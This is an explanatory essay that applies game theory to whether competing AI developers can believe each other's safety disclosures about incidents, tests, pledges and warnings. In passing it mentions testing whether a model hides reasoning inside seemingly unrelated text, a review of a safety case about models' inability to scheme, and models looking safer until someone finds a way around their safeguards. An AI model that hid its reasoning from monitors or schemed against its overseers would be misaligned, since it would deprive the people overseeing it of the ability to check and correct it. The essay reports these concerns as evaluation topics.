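# Can AI developers come to trust each other's unverifiable safety disclosures?

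## What AI developers disclose about safety and what a rival can check

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also make safety disclosures, to the public and sometimes to each other. A safety disclosure is anything a developer says about its incidents, safety tests, dangerous capabilities or safety plans. For example, a company may say that one of its models misbehaved, that a model passed a test, or that it will hold back a release if a test goes badly. Competitors have a practical reason to care whether these statements are true, because a developer can take more time over safety if it believes its rivals are careful, but has a reason to hurry if it suspects they are not.

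A competitor often cannot check a developer's safety disclosures. Whether it can still come to believe them, after enough dealings with the same developer, is mainly a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For AI, the question goes back to 2019, when Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* when competing developers would cooperate on safety. Most of the older theory is about job applicants and sellers of goods, so applying it to AI developers takes some inference.

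### A test that found nothing

A developer might tell a rival that it tested its new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon and found nothing worrying. OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said it had found no evidence that its model GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

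To confirm the claim about weapons, the rival would want the exact version of the model that the developer tested, along with results for a version without safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, warns that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a way around them. The rival would also want the test questions, the logs of each run, and the details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Finally, it would need to know about any tests that the developer ran and left out. This is the hardest item to confirm, because even complete logs of the reported tests don't show whether the developer ran others.

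A rival usually has the developer's report on its model and the public product, if there is one yet. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three such reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed of their time, with the STREAM standard. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but they covered each individual test much less fully. For one set of biological questions, OpenAI's report on its model o3 met 8 of 22. None of the three companies gave full details of how it elicited its model's capabilities or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.

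The o3 report also contains a true result that could mislead. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the organisation SecureBio, asks models to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nobody had lied, since OpenAI had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. But a rival with only the report would have seen no progress in virology. SecureBio, an outsider, found some because it had access to both models.

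More access would help a rival check a safety disclosure, but only up to a point. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) stresses that a reviewer must judge whether a task measures the capability in question, which logs cannot establish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for outside audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Technical substitutes for access, such as re-running part of an evaluation or recording it on secure hardware, were mostly immature when *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveyed them. A competitor has far less access than an auditor, so it could verify much less.

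### Four kinds of disclosure

A negative test result is one kind of safety disclosure among several, and they differ in what could later bear them out.

When a developer reports its own incident, there are usually logs and witnesses, including employees and affected customers. Outsiders affected by the incident can confirm or contradict the report. Such reports are also somewhat credible in themselves, because companies seldom gain by inventing embarrassing events. However, a developer can leave incidents unreported, and near misses are the easiest to omit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an evaluator may be pressured to drop a near miss from a published summary because it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness.

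Claims about a developer's own testing become easier to check once the model is on sale and others can run similar tests, as SecureBio did. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that the company uses only internally, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a developer could understate such a model's risks if no outsider can check. If outsiders later find a dangerous capability that the developer said it had looked for and not found, the developer's statement may still be true, and outsiders may be unable to tell careless testing from dishonest reporting. Written records help somewhat. The Californian law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and mitigate risks, which gives regulators a text to compare with later discoveries.

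A pledge about future conduct is neither true nor false when a company makes it, so a rival can't check it until the time comes to keep it. In 2018 OpenAI promised, in a passage that Askell and colleagues quote, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Until a project comes close, OpenAI would behave the same way whether or not it meant the promise, and even then somebody has to decide whether the project is value-aligned. A pledge to do something specific by a set date is much easier to judge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a similar kind of pledge, in which developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and then report their progress.

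The remaining kind of disclosure is a warning about danger to everyone. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Competitors could inspect neither. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model does meet its Critical threshold. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The release lets others test this claim. Competitors may also see similar abilities appear in their own models, which is perhaps the best confirmation a warning can get. Refuting a warning is harder, because "cannot rule out" is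 compatible with almost any outcome, and if no disaster follows, the precautions may be the reason.

### Cheap talk, evidence and costly signals

The economics paper *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication." A verifiable disclosure comes with evidence that the receiver can check. A costly signal is an act or statement that people believe because an insincere sender would find it too expensive. Michael Spence's classic example is education, which talented workers may acquire partly to show employers that they are talented. An AI developer can send a costly signal by delaying a profitable release over a hazard, because a developer only pretending to worry would be reluctant to lose the income.

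The wording of a claim can determine whether a rival can check it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Anyone with a scale can check the weight, but "best" is too vague to check. "We tested the model thoroughly" is vague in the same way. A score on a named test, for a named version of a public model, is closer to the diamond's weight. The same score is cheap talk while the model is still secret, because rivals can't check it.

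Cheap talk can be informative, depending on whether the speaker wants the listener to hold a true belief. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant who alone knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her answer.

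Even where interests agree, talk may convey no information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages are uninformative. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. In this one, the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make messages informative, and because they are uninformative, the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but it is less absurd for competitors who do have a reason.

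### When silence tells a rival something

If a developer can prove its good results, rivals can take its silence as a sign of bad ones. Grossman illustrates this with a box of apples. Buyers know the box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number, and he can be vague about it but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So every seller with any apples discloses how many he has. Economists call this unravelling: the seller with the best goods discloses their quality, which makes buyers think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on.

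Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of the result as follows. A seller can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium no seller lets buyers underrate its product. Buyers who reason correctly do not overrate products on average. Since they underrate none, they cannot overrate any either, so they know everything that matters to them.

Neither author wrote about AI, but their reasoning applies to it easily. If developers could easily prove their test results, a rival could treat a missing result as a bad one. Without proof, that inference fails, because a developer with an alarming result can claim a clean one just as easily as its honest competitor can. The honest developer therefore gains little by disclosing its result, and a rival can infer little if it doesn't.

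Much AI reporting is only partly verifiable, because a developer may be able to prove the results it shows but not that it has shown them all. Milgrom's model explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify both the product information and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." In a second version, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece he has seen. This assumption protects the buyer because he knows how many pieces exist, whereas a rival developer does not know how many tests the other side ran. If a dangerous model looks harmless in three tests out of ten, its developer can publish only those three, with full evidence, and each will pass a rival's checks.

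Silence also stops being a reliable sign of bad news when the sender might have nothing to report. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's own test is occasionally inconclusive. Sellers with bad results keep quiet, and buyers cannot tell them from sellers whose tests were inconclusive. This is probably common in AI, because evaluation methods are new and unreliable. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes another exception, in which the sender is unsure what the audience wants to hear. A developer may well not know whether news of a dangerous capability would make a competitor more cautious or make it speed up.

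People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Over 45 rounds, receivers kept guessing too high when the sender was silent, and senders with low numbers took advantage by not reporting them. Telling receivers how often senders had reported each number improved their guesses and led to more disclosure. Rival AI developers are more expert than these subjects and presumably more suspicious, so they may not err by as much.

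### Trust and incentives in repeated dealings

The analysis so far treats each exchange in isolation, but AI developers deal with each other for years. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same parties meet many times and can respond to what happened before. Each party has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period compared with this one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a gain of 100 counts as 90 today if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after.

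Askell and colleagues brought this way of thinking to AI safety. In their model a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, while still competing on everything else, and defects if it does not. Call the company's payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. It should cooperate when

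*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of their five factors in favour of cooperation corresponds to a variable in this line. The first is trust, which means a higher *p*. The others are a larger gain from mutual care (*a*), a smaller loss from being careful alone (*b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and a worse result when everyone is careless (*d*).

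Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. The company should then cooperate only if *p* exceeds two thirds. If liability law cuts the prize for exploiting a careful rival (*c*) from 3 to 2, the threshold falls to one half. The same law gives the rival more reason to cooperate too, so the company should also raise its estimate of *p*. Askell and colleagues hold that trust and incentives reinforce each other in this way. The process also works in reverse. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, describes negative spirals in which one party's loss of trust leads others to stop cooperating.

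If a company does better by defecting whether or not its rival cooperates, no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice in a single round. Repetition can change that, because a company that exploits its rival risks retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore expect repeated cooperation problems to be easier to solve than single ones, though they add that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single round.

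Disclosure affects *p* because a company can raise a rival's trust by sharing information about its own intentions and actions. For that reason, the paper calls openness about beliefs, actions and plans critical. It acknowledges that it simplifies greatly by assuming each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. The paper does not model lying, but its payoffs suggest when a company would have a motive to lie. In the example, before the change in the law, a company that cuts corners gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if it is not. The company therefore wants its rival to think that both are being careful, which gives it a motive to issue the same reassuring statement as an honest company. It no longer has that motive when *c* falls to 2.

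## Why a single unverifiable statement tells a rival little

A developer with a motive to mislead may still convey some information, but how much depends on how far its interests differ from the listener's. Economists usually analyze this with the Crawford–Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an informed sender makes a costless statement and a receiver then acts on it. The model is abstract, and applying it to AI developers is an inference.

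### A warning from a biased sender

Suppose a developer has learned how dangerous a new training technique is, measured by a number *θ* between 0 and 1. A rival thinking of using the same technique considers every value of *θ* equally likely. The developer makes a statement, and the rival then chooses a level of caution, *a*.

The rival wants its caution *a* to match the danger *θ*, so its loss is (*a* − *θ*)². The developer wants the rival to be more cautious than that by a bias *b*, so the developer's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². It might want this because an accident at the rival would harm the developer too, while a delay would benefit the developer and harm only the rival. Both sides know *b*.

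The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure. If *b* is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the developer wants a caution of 0.6, so it would report 0.6 to a rival that believed it. A rival that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the developer would then report 0.7. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise statements. If the rival recognises just a few rough ones, the smallest available exaggeration may be bigger than the developer wants.

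Take two statements, "low" and "high", with a dividing point *x* between them. A rival that hears "low" knows only that the danger lies between 0 and *x*, so it picks the middle, *x*/2. If it hears "high", it picks (1 + *x*)/2. A developer that observes a danger of exactly *x* must find the two statements equally good, because otherwise developers just to one side of *x* would switch. Its preferred caution, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the rival's two responses:

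*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The dividing point must be above 0, so two statements can be informative only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the developer would say "high" at every level of danger.

With *b* = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3, and the rival responds to "low" with a caution of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A developer that sees a danger of 0.2 would like a caution of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". The developer can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. Because this developer would rather frighten the rival, the rival learns more from "low", which narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, against 0.7 for "high".

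For longer lists of statements, Wolitzky gives the rule that each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. At *b* = 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which does not fit between 0 and 1. The table below applies the rule to other values of *b*. Its last column compares the rival's average loss with its loss if it heard nothing.

| Bias *b* | Most statements possible | Dividing points | Cut in the rival's average loss |
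|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

So even a crude statement can be quite useful when the bias is small. Its value drops quickly as the bias grows, and a rival that does not know *b* cannot tell which row applies.

Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria divide into ranges like this under much more general assumptions. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, by Kono and Kandori (2021), corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist; the theorem stands.) The babbling equilibrium, in which the rival ignores every message, also exists here, but Wolitzky gives a reason to doubt that it would last. A rival that ignores every message always picks a caution of 0.5. A developer that knows the danger is zero wants a caution of only 0.1, so it would much rather admit that there is no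 danger and get 0. The rival has reason to believe this admission, because the developer's bias is toward exaggerating the danger. With two statements available, the same developer gets 0.15 by saying "low", which is closer to what it wants than the 0 it would get by admitting there is no danger.

The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) finds that a second round of talk raises it to 1/√8, or about 0.35. The developer first says whether the danger is middling or extreme. If it is extreme, a lottery that neither side controls decides whether the talk continues. If it does, the developer then says which extreme it is. Because the developer dislikes the risk that the talk will stop, it is willing to reveal more in the first round. It is hard to picture two companies doing this. Once *b* reaches 1/2, even a trusted go-between cannot make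 the talk informative.

All of this assumes that the developer wants only a limited amount of extra caution. If it wanted its rival to stop work altogether, whatever the danger, it could not credibly say how great the danger was, though it might still be able to say which of two dangers is worse. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a developer could credibly say that a technique worries it more for hacking than for biology. However, the seller has no strong reason to tell the truth either, and Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust. Even a small private interest, such as selling security software, could determine which danger the developer names.

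### What a pledge reveals

With a pledge, the hidden fact is the speaker's own plan. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A pledge is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to keep it. "I'm going to the Italian place" passes both tests when the speaker says it to a friend they want to eat with.

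In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a speaker would promise to cooperate whatever she planned, and would break the promise even if she were believed. The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8, because nobody competes for the rabbits. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag prefers to do the same. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the statement therefore reveals nothing, because the speaker would make it whatever she intended to do.

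Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force, but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They compare it to one firm telling a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker gains from the other's cut even if it intends to cheat, so the offer is not self-signalling. Yet antitrust law bars competitors from talking about prices in this way on the suspicion that such talk works, and experiments generally support that suspicion. They add that the offer would be self-signalling if retaliation left a cheating firm worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

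Their reply is a judgement about how people behave and does not refute Aumann's logic. The reply is most persuasive when the speaker expects the listener to believe her, since stag is then her own best choice. But a little doubt can make hare the better choice, because with these payoffs a hunter should go after stag only if she thinks the other is more than 7/8 likely to do the same.

The earlier example built on the model of Askell and colleagues has the same problem, since a company that planned to cut corners would still promise to be careful. Doubt about the rival's character makes the problem worse. In *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli studied pairs in which each player might either want to match a cooperative partner or always do better by defecting. Letting both players announce, at no cost, that they intended to cooperate did not change the range of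 equilibrium payoffs.

### Competitors talking about their costs

Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, study a case closer to that of commercial rivals. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Each knows its own costs and cannot check the other's. Each wants the other to produce less, and a firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more. Since low-cost firms produce more, every firm wants to pass for a low-cost one. Goltsman and Pavlov proved that direct cheap talk then conveys nothing that affects output, however many rounds the firms agree on in advance. The proof requires that every firm always finds it worth producing, that the firms' costs are unrelated, and that each firm's price falls in a straight line as the other's output rises.

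The firms can do better by reporting their costs privately to a third party, which makes an announcement only when both report high costs. The third party checks nothing and cannot punish anyone, yet in some markets both firms now tell the truth. This is because a firm that falsely reports low costs prevents any announcement, so it learns nothing about its competitor.

In the simplest example, costs are either low or high, and a low-cost firm always produces at full capacity. If capacity is 0.9 units and the chance of low costs is 80%, a high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.024 when both firms tell the truth. If it lies to its competitor directly, it expects 0.047, because a competitor that also has high costs cuts its output almost to nothing. If it lies to the third party, the competitor makes the same cut, but the firm must set its own output without knowing whether the competitor is producing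 a lot or hardly anything, and its expected profit falls to 0.018. A low-cost firm produces 0.9 units regardless, so it has no use for the information and no reason to claim high costs. The scheme depends on these numbers, and if the chance of low costs is only 50%, a high-cost firm does better by lying to the third party than by telling the truth.

An unreliable channel can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) recounts an example by Roger Myerson in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in just one of two situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation they are in. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both players do better than they could with a reliable messenger, because the lack of a message no longer reveals the other situation.

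For AI, the nearest counterpart to a claim of low costs is probably a claim to be far ahead, which a developer might make to discourage a competitor from trying to catch up. Goltsman and Pavlov's impossibility result may not apply to dangers, though, because a hazard in a common technique affects both developers, whereas the firms' costs are unrelated. They note that if the firms had clues about a shared cost, each might prefer to report that it was high so that the other would produce less, but they leave that case open. They also point out that talk can be informative in some models of arms races, because these have several equilibria and different messages can lead the parties to different ones. A race between AI developers may be more like these models than like a market with a single equilibrium.

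### Which way each kind of disclosure leans

None of these papers covers AI safety disclosures, but their question about what the speaker wants the listener to believe applies to all four kinds.

A developer is usually inclined to keep quiet about incidents, so an admission deserves more weight than "we had no incidents this year". A rival should be warier if the developer blames the incident on a technique that the rival relies on more than the developer does.

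A developer can have reasons both to report a negative test result and to withhold it. It wants customers, regulators and rivals to think it careful, which is a reason to say "we found nothing". But if the test concerns a technique that others also use, the same statement encourages them to continue. A developer that wants them to slow down would rather not say it, so its reassurance is more believable, like "low" in the Crawford–Sobel model. By this reasoning, a rival might trust a clean result more if told privately, because no customer or regulator is listening.

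A developer gains if its rivals believe its pledge and take more care, whether or not it plans to keep the pledge. With warnings, developers have an incentive to exaggerate, as in the Crawford–Sobel model, and researchers have modelled warnings between two AI labs. Warnings also have other audiences. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it also told potential customers that the model was powerful and regulators that they might want to step in.

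A shared fear of disaster narrows these conflicts. If an accident at one company would harm them all, each has its own reasons to be careful, and the gap *b* between the caution a rival would choose and the caution others want from it may shrink. If *b* fell from 0.2 to 0.05, a developer could distinguish three levels of danger instead of two, and its statement would reduce the rival's average loss by 81% instead of 27%. Some gap remains as long as the rival bears the losses from its own delay and the speaker does not.

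Shared fear of an accident does less to make pledges credible. It can make a pledge self-committing, because developers then value mutual care more than a lead. But it does not make the pledge self-signalling, because a developer that secretly plans to cut corners and fears an accident has even more reason to want everyone else to be careful.

Mark Dean's lecture *Cheap Talk* (2017) includes a case in which costless pledges do work. Villagers can hunt or stay at home, and each privately knows what hunting would cost him. The hunt is worth 1 to each villager if everyone joins and nothing otherwise. Without talk nobody hunts, because each doubts the others and knows that they doubt him. If they first announce "yes" or "no", there is an equilibrium in which everyone whose cost is at most 1 says "yes", and they all hunt if nobody says "no". A villager with a higher cost gains nothing from a false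 "yes", because the hunt yields nothing unless he joins. Developers would be in this position if a single careless company could cause the disaster and did not benefit from the others' restraint in the meantime. But a careless company probably would benefit, since it could pull ahead while the others held back, and it would then say "yes" too.

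## How the prospect of future dealings can reward honesty

A developer that could gain by deceiving a rival today may tell the truth anyway if it will need the rival's cooperation later, such as sharing incident reports or keeping up safety work that the rival would otherwise cut. The rival can threaten to stop cooperating if it discovers a lie. Whether that threat works depends on how much the developer would gain by lying, how likely the rival is to discover the lie and how soon, and how much the developer cares about the future.

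### When a single lie does not pay

Suppose the developer gains *g* now by lying. With probability *p*, the rival discovers the lie after *L* periods and stops cooperating for good, so the liar loses *l* per period from then on. Let *d* now stand for the liar's discount factor.

A loss of *l* that arrives *L* periods from now counts as *d*ᴸ × *l* today. Each later loss counts as *d* times the one before. Since 1 + *d* + *d*² + … equals 1/(1 − *d*), the whole stream of losses is worth *d*ᴸ × *l*/(1 − *d*). The liar suffers it only if the rival finds out, so honesty is at least as good as lying if

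*g* ≤ *p* × *d*ᴸ × *l*/(1 − *d*).

This is standard repeated-game reasoning. The table uses illustrative numbers, with a gain of 2 from the lie and a loss of 1 for each period of lost cooperation.

| Discount factor *d* | Chance of discovery *p* | Lag *L* | Expected loss from lying | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | 2.15 | No, but only just |
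| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Yes |

In the second row, one more period of delay would make the lie profitable. In the last row, better detection would not deter the lie, because the liar would lose only 1.5 even if discovery after one period were certain.

The chance of discovery, *p*, and the lag, *L*, differ between kinds of safety disclosure. For a false test result, *p* is fairly high and *L* is short if the model goes on sale next quarter, but *p* may be close to zero if the model stays inside the company. For a pledge, *L* is known only if the pledge has a date.

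The rival must also be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake. If it withdraws cooperation over both, an honest developer risks the same loss as a liar and so has less to gain from being honest.

### Why AI developers may discount the future heavily

A discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will still matter next period. If a developer values money next quarter at 98% of money now and sees a 10% chance each quarter that its dealings with the rival will end or stop mattering, its discount factor is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. With the gain and loss from the table, a 50% chance of discovery and a lag of one quarter, the lie becomes worthwhile once the quarterly chance that dealings end or stop mattering exceeds about 18%.

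The most important way the relationship between AI developers could end is probably for one firm to gain a lasting lead. A firm that nobody can catch loses little if its competitors stop cooperating. A takeover or bankruptcy could also end the relationship, but a lasting lead is more troubling because many of these companies are trying to gain one. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). Companies exaggerate in pitch decks, but a developer that believed this would have expected to need its rivals' goodwill for only a few more years.

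By mid-2026 there was little sign of such a lead. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the group's capability index for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since had led for as long. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same research that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Frequent changes of leader should raise *d*, because today's leader can expect to be behind again soon. However, *d* depends on what the developer itself expects. A company that thinks automated research will soon put it permanently ahead may discount the future heavily even if no past lead has lasted.

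Firms have less reason to be honest if they know when their dealings will end. If both firms knew which quarter would be their last as competitors, neither could punish a lie told in that quarter, so neither would believe the other then. A firm that lied in the quarter before would therefore have no trust left to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, back to the present. An uncertain end avoids this problem because there is always some chance of another quarter in which a lie could be punished.

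### What an honest developer gets in return

The loss *l* is how much more a trusted developer gets than a distrusted one. If the rival uses honest reports only for its own benefit, this loss can be too small to deter lying.

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested in the laboratory whether the prospect of future dealings can reward honesty. A sender learns whether an investment is good or bad, which are equally likely, and makes a recommendation. The receiver then invests fully, partly or not at all. Whether the investment is good or bad, the sender earns 1 if the receiver invests fully, 1/3 if partly and 0 if not at all. The pair play repeatedly with a discount factor of 3/4. A receiver who doesn't trust any recommendation does best by always investing partly.

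If the receiver acts on honest reports entirely in his own interest, he invests fully after good news and not at all after bad. An honest sender then averages 1/2 per round, compared with 1/3 if trust collapses, so losing trust lowers her average payoff by only 1/6. She gains 1 by calling a bad investment good. If the receiver always discovers the lie by the next round, the honesty condition requires this gain to be at most three times the loss per round, or 1/2, so the condition fails.

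If the receiver makes a partial investment after honest bad news, the sender averages 2/3 per round. A lie then gains her only 2/3, while losing the receiver's trust lowers her payoff by 1/3 per round. Three times that loss is 1, which is more than she gains by lying, so she does better by being honest. Wilson and Vespa call the extra payment an "information rent".

Most subjects did not find this arrangement on their own. The *Online Appendix to Information Transmission Under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019) gives results for the last eight games of each session. Senders admitted that an investment was bad only 26% of the time. When the pair could chat beforehand, senders admitted it 80% of the time, and receivers invested fully in 86% of the good cases instead of 28%. About three quarters of the chats mentioned the arrangement with the rent, and only 7% of those mentioned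 any punishment for breaking it. Giving receivers more information about senders' honesty had much less effect. When receivers saw after each round what the sender would have said in the other case, senders admitted bad news only 32% of the time.

The subjects were playing for small sums in a laboratory, but the same incentives apply to companies. A company has little reason to keep reporting incidents if a rival uses every report to win over its customers. Developers that want honest bad news from each other would do well to agree beforehand on how they will respond to it.

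### Counting messages when the truth never comes out

If the rival never learns whether a report was true, *p* is zero and the threat to punish lies does not deter them. But the rival can still notice if a developer reports danger far more often than danger could plausibly occur. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) shows how counting messages can support honesty. The paper's main example is abstract, so the version here adds an AI story and specific payoffs.

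Each period, a developer learns whether a new technique is hazardous or harmless. The two are equally likely, and each period's result is independent of the others. The rival hears the developer's report and either holds back or goes ahead.

| Technique | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Developer 2, rival 2 | Developer 1, rival 0 |
| Harmless | Developer 2, rival 0 | Developer 1.5, rival 1 |

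The developer always prefers the rival to hold back, so in a single period it would warn the rival regardless of what it knew, and the rival would ignore the warning. Without information, the rival does best by always holding back, which earns it 1 on average.

Suppose the rival divides time into blocks of 100 periods and allows the developer 50 warnings and 50 reassurances in each. The rival believes every report until the developer has used up one of these quotas, then treats every report in the rest of the block as the other kind. A false warning about a harmless technique gains the developer 0.5 but uses up one of its 50 warnings. If it later has none left for a real hazard, the rival goes ahead and the developer loses 1. The developer therefore does best by telling the truth almost all the time, even if the rival can never detect a lie, and the rival's average payoff rises from 1 to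 nearly 1.5.

The payoff falls short of 1.5 because chance rarely produces exactly 50 hazards. The number will differ from 50 by about four on average, so the rival will respond wrongly to about four of an honest developer's 100 reports. Longer blocks reduce that share, which is about 0.4% with 10,000 periods. But the developer must be patient enough not to care much about when in the block its warnings fall.

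Renault and colleagues also describe a scheme with blocks of only two periods. In the first period, the rival acts on the developer's report. In the second, it does the opposite of what it did in the first, whatever the developer reports. A false warning in the first period therefore leads the rival to go ahead in the second, when the technique may be hazardous. With these payoffs, the developer is honest in the first period if its discount factor is above 2/3.

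The rival is also tempted to use the reports and ignore the quota. In Renault and colleagues' model, the developer can see what the rival does and stops providing information if the rival departs from the scheme. Competitors often cannot see what their rivals do. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, Jain (2026) shows that quotas still discipline a sender who sees neither the receiver's action nor her own payoff, like a doctor who does not know whether a patient takes the medicine.

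However, they work only if the receiver sometimes acts against its own judgement. Once the developer has used up its warnings, the rival must go ahead even if it believes the next one. Jain's definition of equilibrium allows this because it happens in a tiny share of periods and does little harm on average. Jain contrasts this with a 2022 result by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, in which the receiver must act in its own interest at every point. Under that rule, repetition does not help a sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth. The stricter rule seems more realistic for severe hazards, since a company is unlikely to ignore a credible warning of catastrophe just because the developer has used up its warnings.

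A quota also does not guarantee full honesty. In another of Jain's examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one of which is good. Regardless of which is good, the think tank prefers reform 2 to reform 1, and either to none. The lawmaker will adopt a reform if at least 75% sure that it is the good one. If the think tank must recommend each reform half the time, it can be fully honest, and its average payoff is 3/2. If it may recommend reform 2 two thirds of the time, those recommendations are right only 75% of the time, but that is enough for the lawmaker to follow them, and the think tank's average payoff rises to 5/3. Under both quotas, its payoff depends only on how often the lawmaker adopts each reform, so, like the seller with two goods in Wolitzky's lecture, it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth within the quota.

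### What counting cannot catch

A developer can lie without changing the totals if its false reports offset each other. For example, it might exaggerate the dangers of some techniques that its rival uses and play down the dangers of an equal number that it relies on itself. Jain proved that if each period's facts are independent of the last, no statistical test of the messages can catch such swaps. The quota deters them only when the developer loses more from one half of the swap than it gains from the other, as in the example with hazardous and harmless techniques.

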